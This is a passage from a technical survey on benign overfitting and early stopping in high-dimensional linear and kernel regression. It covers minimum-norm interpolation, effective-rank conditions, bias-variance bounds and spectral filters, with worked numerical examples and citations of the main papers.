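# Benign overfitting and early stopping in high-dimensional linear and kernel regression

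## Fitting noise exactly, stopping early, and how error is measured

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training data exactly, including the random errors, and still predicts new data well. Early stopping is the older practice of ending training before the model fits the data exactly. Researchers have studied both most closely in linear and kernel regression, because they can write down the fitted model at every moment of training and compute its error. The interest comes from large neural networks, which often fit their training sets perfectly and still predict well. Linear regression is about the simplest setting where this can happen.

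A model that reproduces every training label interpolates the data. The term "benign overfitting" is still in use, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, prefer "benign interpolation" because they take overfitting to imply bad prediction, which makes the older term sound like a contradiction.

### The regression problem

Take n training examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y. The input is a list of p numbers (a patient's gene activity, say) and the label is a single number (the patient's blood pressure). The linear model supposes that

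y = x·θ* + ε,

where θ* is an unknown list of p coefficients and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², which no knowledge of x helps to predict. An estimator turns the training data into a guess θ̂. To interpolate, the guess must satisfy x_i·θ̂ = y_i for all n examples. That makes n equations in p unknowns, and once p exceeds n they generally have infinitely many solutions. Most of the theory concerns the solution with the smallest norm ‖θ̂‖, the minimum-norm interpolator, also called ridgeless regression. If the matrix X has the training inputs as its rows and y now stands for the column of labels, the formula is θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

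Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, judge an estimator by its excess risk,

E[(y − x·θ̂)²] − E[(y − x·θ*)²],

with both averages taken over a fresh example. The subtraction removes the σ² that even perfect knowledge of θ* could not avoid. A second way of writing the same quantity is more revealing. The covariance matrix C = E[xxᵀ] has eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, which record how much the inputs vary along each of p perpendicular directions; the whole list is the spectrum. In those coordinates the excess risk equals

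Σ λ_i (θ̂_i − θ*_i)².

So an error of 1 in a coefficient adds 1 to the prediction error where the eigenvalue is 1, but only 0.0001 where the eigenvalue is 0.0001. Interpolating noise therefore does little harm if the noise ends up in coefficients for directions along which inputs barely vary. Bartlett and colleagues measure how many such directions there are with two "effective ranks", and state their theorem in terms of these ranks.

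The excess risk splits in two. All the estimators compared below are linear in the labels, meaning θ̂ = Ay for some matrix A that depends only on the inputs. Substituting y = Xθ* + ε gives

θ̂ − θ* = (AX − I)θ* + Aε.

The term containing θ* is signal that the estimator distorts or omits, and its contribution to the excess risk is the bias. The term containing ε is noise that enters the estimate, and it contributes the variance, σ² times the trace of AᵀCA. Because the noise has mean zero, the cross term averages to zero, so the bias and variance add. For the minimum-norm interpolator, AX is the projection onto the span of the n training inputs, so the bias comes entirely from the part of θ* outside that span.

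An interpolator's error depends on where it is measured. At a training input x_i, the interpolator returns y_i, which differs from the noise-free value by ε_i, so its average squared error at the training inputs is σ² however much data one collects. Fitting the noise can therefore be harmless only at new inputs. A harmless interpolator stays close to the true function at most inputs but departs from it near each training input to fit the noisy label.

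### Kernel regression as linear regression

A kernel k(x, z) measures the similarity of two inputs. Common choices are the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−z‖²/2h²) and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x−z‖/h), where h is the length scale. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x).

The kernel prediction is linear in features of x, though not in x itself, because every positive definite kernel is an inner product of features, k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z). For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel (x·z)² expands to x_1²z_1² + 2x_1x_2z_1z_2 + x_2²z_2², which is the inner product of (x_1², √2x_1x_2, x_2²) and (z_1², √2z_1z_2, z_2²). The formula for the minimum-norm interpolator uses the training inputs only through their inner products with one another and with the new input, so we can replace each inner product with k without computing any features.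 XXᵀ becomes the n×n matrix K with entries k(x_i, x_j), and the weights are α = K⁻¹y. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) describes kernel machines as linear regression in an infinite-dimensional space. For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, the number of features p is infinite, while the input dimension d is unchanged. The norm to minimise is now a norm on functions, and smoother functions have smaller norms.

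The kernel also has its own spectrum. One can choose the features to be √λ_i·e_i(x), where the functions e_i are orthonormal under the input distribution. The λ_i are then the eigenvalues of the feature covariance and play the same role as the eigenvalues of C did earlier. They decay quickly for a very smooth kernel such as the Gaussian and more slowly for the rougher Laplace kernel.

Bartlett and colleagues assume that the coordinates of the input, once rotated and rescaled to unit variance, are statistically independent. Kernel features generally cannot satisfy this assumption, because infinitely many of them are functions of the same d numbers. A theorem about linear regression with independent coordinates is therefore only a guide to kernel regression, especially when d is small.

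### Three estimators as filters

To stop early one needs a path to stop on. Gradient descent supplies it: start from θ = 0 and take small steps that reduce the squared training error. In the limit of infinitely small steps the path becomes a smooth curve, called gradient flow, that obeys

dθ/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xθ)/n.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the idea of stopping such an iteration early to work on ill-posed linear problems in the 1970s and on neural networks in 1989. It compares the path with ridge regression, which balances fit to the data against the size of θ by minimising (1/n)‖y − Xθ‖² + ρ‖θ‖².

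Both have exact solutions, and both become simple in the right coordinates. Let s be an eigenvalue of the sample covariance XᵀX/n, the matrix one can compute from the training inputs. (The λ_i describe the whole population of inputs, and with p large the two sets of eigenvalues can lie far apart.) Along the direction belonging to s, each estimator fits a definite fraction of what the labels contain:

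- interpolation fits 1, for every s above zero;
- ridge regression fits s/(s+ρ);
- gradient flow fits 1 − e^(−ts).

A function of this kind is a spectral filter. Suppose the data have just two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.01.

| Estimator | Fitted where s = 1 | Fitted where s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, t = 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Ridge, ρ = 0.1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Gradient flow, t = 1,000 | 100% | 99.995% |
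| Ridge, ρ = 0.001 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| Interpolation | 100% | 100% |

Gradient flow takes time roughly 1/s to fit a direction, so at t = 10 it has fit the strong direction almost completely and the weak one very little. Ridge with ρ = 1/t fits the weak direction by almost the same amount but shrinks the strong one by 9%. Ali and colleagues note that no choice of ρ as a function of t makes the two filters identical, though ρ = 1/t makes them roughly similar.

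As t grows without limit, or as ρ shrinks to zero, both filters tend to 1 wherever s is positive. Where s is zero, in directions that the training inputs do not reach, both filters are always zero. Both paths therefore end at the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits the data exactly and has no component outside the span of the training inputs. If the initial θ has a component outside that span, gradient descent ends at a different interpolator, because each step adds a combination of training inputs and so never changes that component.

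The filters also show what stopping buys. Write g for the fraction fitted and θ*_s for the true coefficient along the direction with eigenvalue s. The expected squared error of that coefficient is

(1−g)²(θ*_s)² + g²σ²/(ns),

bias first and variance second. For the weak direction, with s = 0.01, interpolation has no bias and a variance of 100σ²/n. Stopping at t = 10 cuts the variance to 0.91σ²/n and leaves a bias of 82% of the squared coefficient. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much signal the weak direction holds.

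### The textbook expectation, and what upset it

This calculation underlies the traditional distrust of exact fits. If the sample eigenvalue s is close to the true λ, a fully fitted direction adds λ·σ²/(ns), or about σ²/n, to the excess risk. Fitting p directions then adds about σ²p/n, as in least squares with few parameters, so a model flexible enough to fit n labels exactly would have an excess risk as large as the noise variance σ². This estimate depends on s staying close to λ. When p is near n, some sample eigenvalues are far too small and the variance is much larger than the estimate. When p is much larger than n, sample eigenvalues can instead exceed the true ones, which makes the variance smaller than the estimate.

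Textbooks taught as a rule that a model should not fit its training data exactly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a book on nonparametric statistics that rejects one procedure because the result might interpolate the data "and hence is not a reasonable estimate", and a popular reference work that says a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The rule rested partly on intuition, though statistical learning theory seemed to support it. The theory's central theorem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain it, guarantees that training error is a good indication of true error if and only if the class of available models has limited capacity, roughly the ability to fit arbitrary labels. But they also point out that this guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of the data, so a model without it can still do well on a particular distribution.

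Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged the intuition in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1.65 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a standard ten-class dataset, first with the true labels and then with random ones. With the true labels and no regularisers, the network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. With random labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. When only some labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and their test error rose steadily with the level of corruption towards 90%, the error rate of chance. They were evidently learning the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

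That result shows that a model can fit its training data exactly and still make useful predictions. It gives little indication of how much memorising the noise raised the error, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the errors with the best achievable at each level of corruption. They saw no gain from early stopping on CIFAR10. On the larger ImageNet, without regularisers, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%, but they call the gain only potential because they used the test images to find the peak. They also tried kernel methods. Solving Kα = y on MNIST's handwritten digits gave a test error of 1.2%, which adding a penalty did not improve. On CIFAR10, with features from a random convolutional network, a penalty reduced the error from 17% to 15%.

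Belkin and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2018, using kernel machines instead of networks. One of their synthetic problems has inputs with 50 coordinates, only one of them informative, and two overlapping classes that even an ideal classifier confuses about 15.9% of the time. They replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and fitted all the labels exactly with Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The interpolating classifiers stayed close to the best possible error throughout, and still did better than chance with 80% of the labels randomized. At that level, though, the ideal classifier is wrong about 43% of the time and random guessing 50%, so even guessing comes close to the best possible error. The same experiment on the ten digits of MNIST is more informative, because the corresponding figures are about 72% and 90%.

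They also found that on six real datasets, test error mostly held steady or kept falling as training approached an exact fit, so early stopping helped little or not at all. In a synthetic problem with well-separated classes, corrupting just 1% of the labels raised the norm of the interpolating solution more than tenfold, but its test error stayed at the ideal level, so a large norm evidently did not imply high test error.

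### Three questions about an interpolator

In these experiments, "performs well" means a low misclassification rate at the sample sizes tested. The theorems mostly concern squared error as n grows, where "performs well" can mean at least three different things.

One is consistency, which means that the excess risk goes to zero as n increases. Belkin's survey gives examples of consistent and inconsistent interpolating methods other than minimum-norm regression. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It interpolates, and with unlimited data its misclassification rate is at most twice the ideal rate, but it may get no closer than that. Simplicial interpolation divides the space between the data points into high-dimensional triangles and is linear on each. Its excess risk is of order 1/√d, which is small in high dimension but does not go to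 zero as n increases with d fixed. A weighted average of neighbours, with weights that become infinite at the data points, is consistent even when the data are noisy.

A stricter standard than consistency also considers how fast the error shrinks. Estimators with excess risk 1/√n and 1/n are both consistent, but at n = 10,000 the first has a hundred times the excess risk of the second. An estimator is minimax optimal when its worst error over a stated class of problems shrinks as fast as any method's could, up to a constant factor. The class is usually defined by a capacity condition on how fast the eigenvalues decay and a source condition on how strongly the signal is concentrated in the directions with large eigenvalues. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, distinguish these worst-case results from comparisons on individual problems. They say that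 one algorithm dominates another if its risk is at most a constant factor larger on every problem. The two approaches can rank the same pair of methods differently.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, observe that a proof of benign overfitting does not show practitioners whether stopping training earlier would have been better. They define the best stopping time as the t between zero and infinity that minimizes test error, with infinity standing for interpolation. This is an oracle quantity because it depends on the true test error. Estimating it in practice requires held-out data or a stopping rule, and either adds some error.

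An interpolator with excess risk 3/n may be consistent and minimax optimal, yet do worse at every sample size than the same model stopped early with excess risk 1/n. Belkin acknowledges that in some models a little regularisation is provably better than an exact fit. Conversely, an exact fit can be the best point on the training path without being consistent. When the input dimension grows in proportion to the sample size, so does the number of unknowns, and no point on the path need be consistent. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová construct a kernel for this setting whose risk is lowest at the end of training.

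## The case that fitting noise can be harmless in linear regression

The textbook estimate that fitting n noisy labels exactly adds about σ² to the test error can be far too high when p is much larger than n. Bartlett and colleagues proved which spectra of the input covariance bring this added error close to zero. The added error depends on how many directions the inputs barely vary in, and how evenly the variation is spread over those directions.

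### Two effective ranks

Cut the list of eigenvalues after the k-th, and call the k largest the head and the rest the tail. Two numbers describe the tail:

r_k = Σ_(i>k) λ_i / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (Σ_(i>k) λ_i)² / Σ_(i>k) λ_i²

If the tail consists of m equal eigenvalues, r_k and R_k both equal m, and they are smaller than m if the eigenvalues are unequal. For example, one eigenvalue of 1 followed by 99 of 0.01 gives r_0 ≈ 2 and R_0 ≈ 3.9, although there are 100 directions. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k², and R_k never exceeds the number of nonzero eigenvalues in the tail.

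### The theorem

The theorem assumes that inputs and labels have mean zero and that the rotated and rescaled coordinates are independent and subgaussian, meaning that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The noise must also be subgaussian and have mean zero for every input, which makes the best predictor linear. A technical condition requires the n training inputs to stay linearly independent when any single eigendirection is removed. Jointly Gaussian data with more than n nonzero eigenvalues satisfy all these assumptions.

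Now let k* be the smallest k at which the tail has a large effective rank compared with the sample:

k* = min{k ≥ 0 : r_k ≥ bn}.

Here b, like c and c_1 below, is a constant greater than 1 that depends only on how heavy the tails of the rescaled coordinates are. There are two cases. If k* ≥ n/c_1, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c, and the interpolator keeps an error proportional to the noise. If k* < n/c_1, then for Gaussian noise of variance σ² the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

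c‖θ*‖²λ_1 · max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)} + c·ln(1/δ)·σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*),

for any δ that is not exponentially small in n. The part with θ* bounds the bias and the part with σ² bounds the variance. Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound: the expected excess risk is at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_k*). The variance is therefore known up to a constant factor for every spectrum, at every sample size.

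For the variance to be small, k* must be much smaller than n and R_k* much larger than n. Because R_k* cannot exceed the number of tail directions, the model needs many more parameters than examples. If p is only slightly above n, the model can interpolate, but its variance will not be small.

The bias term is cruder and requires r_0, the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest, to be small compared with n. A condition like this is necessary for any guarantee that covers every θ* of a given length. When r_0 exceeds n by more than a logarithmic factor, some θ*, with noise of matching size, gives an excess risk of at least a constant fraction of ‖θ*‖²λ_1 with probability at least 1/4.

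### Why many small directions make the noise harmless

The proof rests on the n×n matrix XXᵀ of inner products between training inputs, which the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator inverts. This matrix is a sum over directions,

XXᵀ = Σ λ_i z_i z_iᵀ,

where z_i lists the n rescaled coordinates of the training inputs along direction i. Split the sum at k. The head contributes k simple matrices of rank one. The tail contributes a matrix whose diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the tails of the inputs, each about Σ_(i>k) λ_i, and whose other entries are inner products between the tails of different inputs. Those average zero.

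When r_k ≥ bn, all n eigenvalues of the tail matrix lie within a constant factor of Σ_(i>k) λ_i. The tail then acts much like a multiple of the identity, and

XXᵀ ≈ X_head X_headᵀ + (Σ_(i>k) λ_i) I.

Ridge regression on the head alone inverts a matrix of this form, with nρ in place of Σ_(i>k) λ_i. So the interpolator fits the head as ridge regression would with penalty ρ = Σ_(i>k) λ_i / n, which is called the implicit ridge because nobody set it.

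The condition r_k ≥ bn means that the implicit ridge is at least b times the largest eigenvalue in the tail, as multiplying both sides by λ_(k+1)/n shows. If the condition fails, direction k+1 alone contributes an eigenvalue of about nλ_(k+1) to the tail matrix, which is too large for the matrix to resemble a multiple of the identity. So k* is roughly the number of eigenvalues that exceed the implicit ridge.

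The variance follows from the same split. Each of the k head directions adds at most a constant times σ²/n, as in least squares with few parameters, so together they add at most a constant times σ²k/n. In a tail direction, the noise adds roughly √λ_i z_iᵀε / Σ_(j>k) λ_j to the coefficient θ̂_i, and the mean square of this term is nλ_iσ² / (Σ_(j>k) λ_j)². The excess risk weights this by λ_i, and summing over the tail gives σ²n/R_k.

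### A worked example

Take n = 100, one eigenvalue of 1 and 9,999 eigenvalues of 0.001. With nothing removed, r_0 is about 11, far below n. With the large eigenvalue removed, r_1 and R_1 are both 9,999, about a hundred times n. Hence k* = 1 for any b up to 99, and

k*/n + n/R_k* = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

The variance is about 0.02σ², one-fiftieth of the textbook estimate. The tail eigenvalues sum to about 10, so the implicit ridge is about 0.1.

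In this example, the tail of a training input has squared length of about 10, and its inner product with the tail of any other input is typically about ±0.1. To fit the noise ε_i at a training input, the interpolator adds ε_i/10 times that input's tail to its coefficient vector. This changes the prediction by ε_i at that training input, but only by about ±0.01ε_i at a new input. A hundred such contributions with random signs have a total variance of 100 × 0.0001σ² = 0.01σ², which is the n/R_k* term. The strong direction accounts for the other 0.01σ².

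The theorem leaves its constants open, so 0.02σ² could be off by a sizeable factor. A sharper approximation has no free constants. As Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, state it, one first solves

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n

for κ, then sets D = Σ λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)², and the variance is σ²D/(n − D). A long line of earlier work justifies the formula for Gaussian and similar data. Here κ comes out at 0.0999, almost exactly the implicit ridge, and the variance at 0.018σ².

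Now change the spectrum to λ_i = i^(−2). The eigenvalues beyond the k-th sum to about 1/k, and dividing by λ_(k+1) gives r_k ≈ k. The effective rank therefore reaches bn only when k itself is about bn, so k* is of order n and the theorem gives a variance of at least σ²/c at every sample size. The implicit ridge shows what goes wrong. At n = 100 the eigenvalues beyond the hundredth sum to about 0.01, which makes a ridge of 0.0001, no larger than the hundredth eigenvalue. Infinitely many directions remain in the tail, but its leading few hold too much of its weight for the noise to spread out. More data do not help, because the picture looks the same at every n. (In the formula above the variance tends to σ² itself.)

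### Which spectra qualify

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariances benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero as n grows. Few fixed covariances in infinitely many dimensions meet these conditions. For eigenvalues of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i+1), they prove that the spectrum is benign if and only if α = 1 and β > 1. If α is above 1, the eigenvalues fall too fast and k* is of order n, as in the example just given. If α is below 1, or α = 1 and β is at most 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum and the bias condition fails.

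Even for the critical spectrum, the variance falls slowly. There r_k grows like k·ln k, so k*/n and n/R_k* are both of order 1/ln n, and the variance falls like σ²/ln n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million doubles ln n and so halves the variance, up to constants, whereas a variance proportional to 1/n would fall by a factor of a thousand.

The conditions for benign overfitting change when the dimension p is finite and grows with the sample size n. Suppose the eigenvalues decay exponentially, which alone would rule out benign overfitting, but a little isotropic noise in the inputs raises each of the p eigenvalues by a small amount ε. The result is a spiked spectrum, with a few large eigenvalues above a flat floor. Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the floor's total, εp, is small compared with n but not exponentially small.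 The last condition is needed because the implicit ridge is now about εp/n. Exponentially decaying eigenvalues drop below this level after roughly ln(n/(εp)) directions, so k* is small compared with n unless the floor is so low that the logarithm reaches the order of n.

For example, when p = n² and ε = 1/n², their bound on the excess risk is of order (ln n)/n. At n = 1,000, (ln n)/n is about 0.007, compared with about 0.14 for 1/ln n.

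The spectrum with λ_i = i^(−1/2) for the first p directions and zero afterwards is also benign whenever p grows faster than n but more slowly than n². The exponent can also vary with n. If λ_i = i^(−(1+α_n)), the excess risk is of order 1/(α_n·n) + α_n as long as this is below 1, so α_n = 1/√n gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting typically occurs when the spectrum decays slowly in a large but finite dimension, and that the infinite-dimensional case is unusual.

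### Isotropic data: the noise disappears and so does the signal

If all the eigenvalues are equal, small variance is easy to get. What suffers is the bias. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, computed both exactly for the proportional regime, in which p and n grow together with their ratio fixed. For isotropic inputs with unit variance and p > n, the limits are

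bias = ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p), variance = σ²/(p/n − 1).

At p = 2n, the variance is σ² and the interpolator misses half the signal. At p = 10n, the variance falls to 0.11σ², but the interpolator misses 90% of the signal. As p approaches n from above, the variance grows without limit, which produces the peak in the "double descent" curve of test error against model size.

The bias is this large because, on average, only a fraction n/p of the squared length of a fixed θ* lies in the span of the training inputs. A predictor that always outputs zero has excess risk ‖θ*‖². When ‖θ*‖² ≤ σ², the interpolator is worse than this zero predictor at every p > n. When ‖θ*‖² = 5σ², the interpolator does best at p ≈ 1.8n, where its excess risk is about 3.5σ², compared with 5σ² for the zero predictor. When p is far above n in an isotropic problem of this kind, fitting the noise adds little error, but the interpolator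 does little or no better than the zero predictor.

Hastie and colleagues also studied a model in which learning succeeds. Every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. Adding features therefore adds information about the hidden variables, and for natural parameter choices the excess risk keeps falling as p/n grows beyond 1. The spectrum is again spiked, with a few large eigenvalues and the rest equal and smaller, and θ* lies in the span of the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

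### Where the signal has to be

The bias bound in the original theorem uses only the length of θ*, so it cannot distinguish a signal in the head from one in the tail. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, found a bound that can, and extended the theory to interpolation's neighbour, ridge regression with a penalty ρ. Up to constants, and for a suitable k such as k*, their upper bounds are

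bias: Σ_(i>k) λ_iθ*_i² + ρ̃² Σ_(i≤k) θ*_i²/λ_i

variance: σ²(k/n + Σ_(i>k) λ_i² / (nρ̃²))

with ρ̃ = ρ + Σ_(i>k) λ_i / n. The set penalty and the implicit one simply add up, and the condition that defines k* now compares the eigenvalues with their sum. Interpolation is the case ρ = 0.

The interpolator learns almost nothing in the tail, so all of the signal's energy there counts as error. In the head, the bias is the same as a ridge penalty ρ̃ would cause. In the worked example, if all the signal lies in the strong direction, the original bound gives a bias of order √(r_0/n) ≈ 0.33 times θ*_1², while the new bound gives ρ̃² = 0.01 times θ*_1². If the signal lies in the 9,999 weak directions instead, nearly all of it is lost. Benign overfitting therefore needs the signal to lie in a few strong directions and the noise to be spread over very many weak ones.

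Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate this with 60 noisy samples of the curve cos(3x) and 2,000 cosine features. With equal weights on the features, the interpolator passes through every data point and is close to zero everywhere else. With weight 1/m on the m-th cosine, it follows the curve between the data points and fits the noise with high-frequency cosines. This shows how signal and noise can separate, but the error does not go to zero, because the weights 1/m give eigenvalues proportional to m^(−2), a spectrum for which the variance does not vanish.

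An explicit ridge penalty adds to the interpolator's implicit one. In the worked example, setting ρ = 0.1 doubles the total ridge. By the ridge version of the sharper formula, the variance falls from 0.018σ² to 0.0095σ² and the bias rises from 0.0084θ*_1² to 0.028θ*_1². This penalty lowers their sum if θ*_1² is below about 0.45σ² and raises it if θ*_1² is above that. When the signal is strong, the implicit ridge alone can be too large, and Tsigler and Bartlett give conditions under which the best penalty is negative.

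### Which assumptions have since been relaxed

The assumption that the coordinates are independent rules out most real features. In their upper bounds, Tsigler and Bartlett replace it with the property that the proof uses, which is that with high probability the eigenvalues of the tail matrix (plus any penalty) lie within a constant factor of one another. For subgaussian inputs without a penalty, they show that this property amounts to two conditions. The tail must have an effective rank of at least order n, as before, and none of the n training inputs can have a tail much shorter than is typical.

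The length requirement matters because the spectrum alone does not decide whether overfitting is benign when the coordinates may depend on one another. For example, multiplying each input from any subgaussian distribution by either √2 or zero, according to a separate fair coin toss, leaves the covariance and all the effective ranks unchanged. But about half the training inputs are then zero, so their labels cannot be fitted.

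The lower bounds require stronger assumptions than the upper bounds. Tsigler and Bartlett assume independent coordinates to bound the variance from below. For the bias, they assume that the rescaled coordinates are exchangeable and average over random signs of the entries of θ*. With dependent features, the upper bounds hold whenever the tail matrix is well conditioned, but the true error might be smaller. They interpret this gap as showing that any better bound would need specific knowledge of the distribution. In their 2026 comparison of algorithms, Wu and colleagues keep the independence assumption, which they call "somewhat restrictive", because it lets them combine all the earlier results they need.

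Some work also addresses heavy-tailed inputs, for which extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the tail matrix can behave well when the inputs have only slightly more than four finite moments, provided the lengths of the tails concentrate and a modified effective rank is large compared with n. This is only one part of the argument, and their full risk bounds still assume subgaussian inputs, though they do not believe the assumption is essential. Shang (2021), in *Benign overfitting without concentration*, derives a sufficient condition from a "small-ball" assumption, which requires only that the coordinates are not too often close to zero. That result still assumes subgaussian noise independent of the input, and it has no matching lower bound.

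Noise that depends on the input is harder to handle. Shamir (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, constructed a problem in which the best linear predictor has an error that depends on the input, as happens when the true function is not linear. Tsigler and Bartlett say that their bounds fail for this problem even though the eigenvalues of the tail matrix stay within a constant factor of one another.

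An experiment by Imanov and colleagues shows that dependence can matter on real data too. They computed 3,000 random features of 1,797 images of handwritten digits and interpolated pure noise at 300 of the images. The variance was about 1.3σ², compared with 1.1σ² from the formula that uses only the spectrum, so these features were already far from benign. They then stretched the 20 strongest directions by a factor of 1,000. According to the formula, this should not change the variance, because those directions already stood well above the implicit ridge. In simulation, the variance rose to about 3.4σ². The researchers attribute the gap to dependence between strong and weak coordinates, which no theory based on the spectrum alone can capture.

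### Are the conditions too narrow?

An obvious objection is that benign overfitting is a curiosity. A fixed infinite-dimensional spectrum must sit on a knife edge, and every other example lets the covariance change with n, which the covariance of an actual data source does not do. For fixed spectra in infinite dimension the objection is right, and Bartlett and colleagues say much the same. For high but finite dimension it is better to ask about a range of sample sizes than about a limit. Here is the spectrum of the worked example again, one eigenvalue of 1 and 9,999 of 0.001, with the signal in the strong direction, evaluated with the sharper formula while n changes:

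| n | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025σ² | 0.27θ*_1² |
| 100 | 0.018σ² | 0.0084θ*_1² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.00009θ*_1² |
| 5,000 | 1.0σ² | 0.000002θ*_1² |

With the same data source, fitting noise is harmless for practical purposes at a hundred examples and harmful at five thousand. As n grows, there are fewer weak directions per example to spread the noise across, and at n = p the variance becomes infinite. Beyond that point the model can no longer interpolate, and ordinary least squares has variance σ²/(n/p − 1), which takes about 550,000 examples to fall back to 0.018σ². Collecting more data without changing the model may therefore reduce accuracy. But when p is very large, fitting noise is harmless over a wide range of n, and this doesn't require finely tuned eigenvalues.

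Imanov and colleagues proved a sharper version of the complaint. Start with one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n², for which the variance goes to zero. Then raise n of the small eigenvalues from 1/n² to 1/n. Each changes by less than 1/n, and they make up a vanishing share of the spectrum, yet the variance now tends to 0.171σ². This happens because the implicit ridge was about 1/n before the change, so the raised eigenvalues are comparable to it, and the interpolator fits each of them by about 38%. Each partial fit to the noise adds variance of order σ²/n, and n of them add up to a constant. In a simulation with n = 240 and 57,600 weak directions, the variance was already close to this limit.

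Imanov and colleagues largely answer this objection in the same work. Let v = V/(V + σ²), where V is the variance. They prove that a rank-k change to the covariance, however large, changes v in the formula by at most 3k/n. Adding a few enormous eigenvalues or deleting a few features therefore does almost no harm. They also show that an eigenvalue's influence fades quickly as it moves away from the implicit ridge in either direction. To make a benign spectrum harmful, one has to move a number of eigenvalues comparable to n close to the implicit ridge, or change the tail enough to move the ridge itself. Whether real features have that many eigenvalues near the ridge is an empirical question, and the answer can change with the sample size.

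## The case for stopping early

An interpolator's only ridge is the implicit one from the small eigenvalues. When λ_i = i^(−2), that ridge is too small at every sample size, and fitting the noise adds about σ² to the error. Stopping gradient descent at time t adds a second ridge, whose size the user chooses. Wu and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the early-stopped estimate satisfies the upper bound that Tsigler and Bartlett found for ridge regression, with 1/t in place of the penalty ρ. The total ridge is 1/t + Σ_(i>k) λ_i / n. Gradient descent fits the directions with eigenvalues well above this total and leaves the others mostly unfitted. If the eigenvalues follow a power law i^(−a) with a > 1, the second term is negligible at any sensible stopping time, so the cutoff is about 1/t.

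### Training time as a smoothing parameter

An early proof that stopping can be optimal came from work on boosting, which builds a predictor by repeatedly applying a crude fitting method. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, studied the version for squared error, which fits a heavy smoother to the labels, fits it again to the residuals, adds the two fits, and repeats. If the smoother fits a fraction s of the labels' component along some direction, m repetitions raise that fraction to 1 − (1−s)^(m+1). For small s this is nearly the gradient-flow filter 1 − e^(−ms), with the number of repetitions as the training time. The bias falls exponentially with m. The variance rises in ever smaller steps towards σ², the variance of an exact fit at the training inputs, where Bühlmann and Yu measure error.

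Their optimality theorem covers functions of one variable with ν derivatives and uses a smoothing spline as the crude method. For every ν at or above the spline's order, some number of repetitions achieves an error of order n^(−2ν/(2ν+1)), the best possible rate. A cubic spline, which has order 2, reaches n^(−4/5) after about n^(4/5) repetitions when ν = 2, and n^(−6/7) after only about n^(4/7) repetitions when ν = 3, so a smoother function calls for an earlier stop. In a simulation with a very smooth function and 1,000 examples, the best number of repetitions gave an error 12% below that of the best single cubic spline. With 10 examples the error was 28% higher, because even one application of the spline being repeated fit too much noise.

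In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (2007), Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto extend the theory to general kernels and to error at new inputs. They compare two gradient descent paths that start at zero. The first minimizes the true expected error, which would require unlimited data, and converges to the true function. The second minimizes the error on the sample, gradually departs from the first, and usually ends at an overfitted solution. The distance from the first path to the true function gives the bias, and the gap between the paths gives the variance. They bound the squared gap by a multiple of t²/n. This bound is very loose, and they acknowledge that their rates are suboptimal.

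With random inputs, the sample covariance and the true covariance have different eigenvectors, so one cannot follow both paths direction by direction in the same coordinates. Yao and colleagues recount that Bauer, Pereverzev and Rosasco overcame this difficulty for true functions with a finite kernel norm, and obtained the best rate that holds regardless of how the eigenvalues decay. A faster rate requires an assumption about that decay.

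### The capacity and source conditions

The capacity condition says that the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as a power law: λ_i ≤ C·i^(−a) for some a > 1. A larger a means fewer directions of any consequence. The source condition says how strongly the signal favours the large eigenvalues:

Σ λ_i^(1−2r) θ*_i² ≤ 1.

At r = 1/2, this condition is ‖θ*‖² ≤ 1. For larger r, the weights λ_i^(1−2r) grow as λ_i shrinks, so the signal must have very little in the directions where λ_i is small. For spline kernels in one dimension, ar is roughly the number of derivatives that the true function has.

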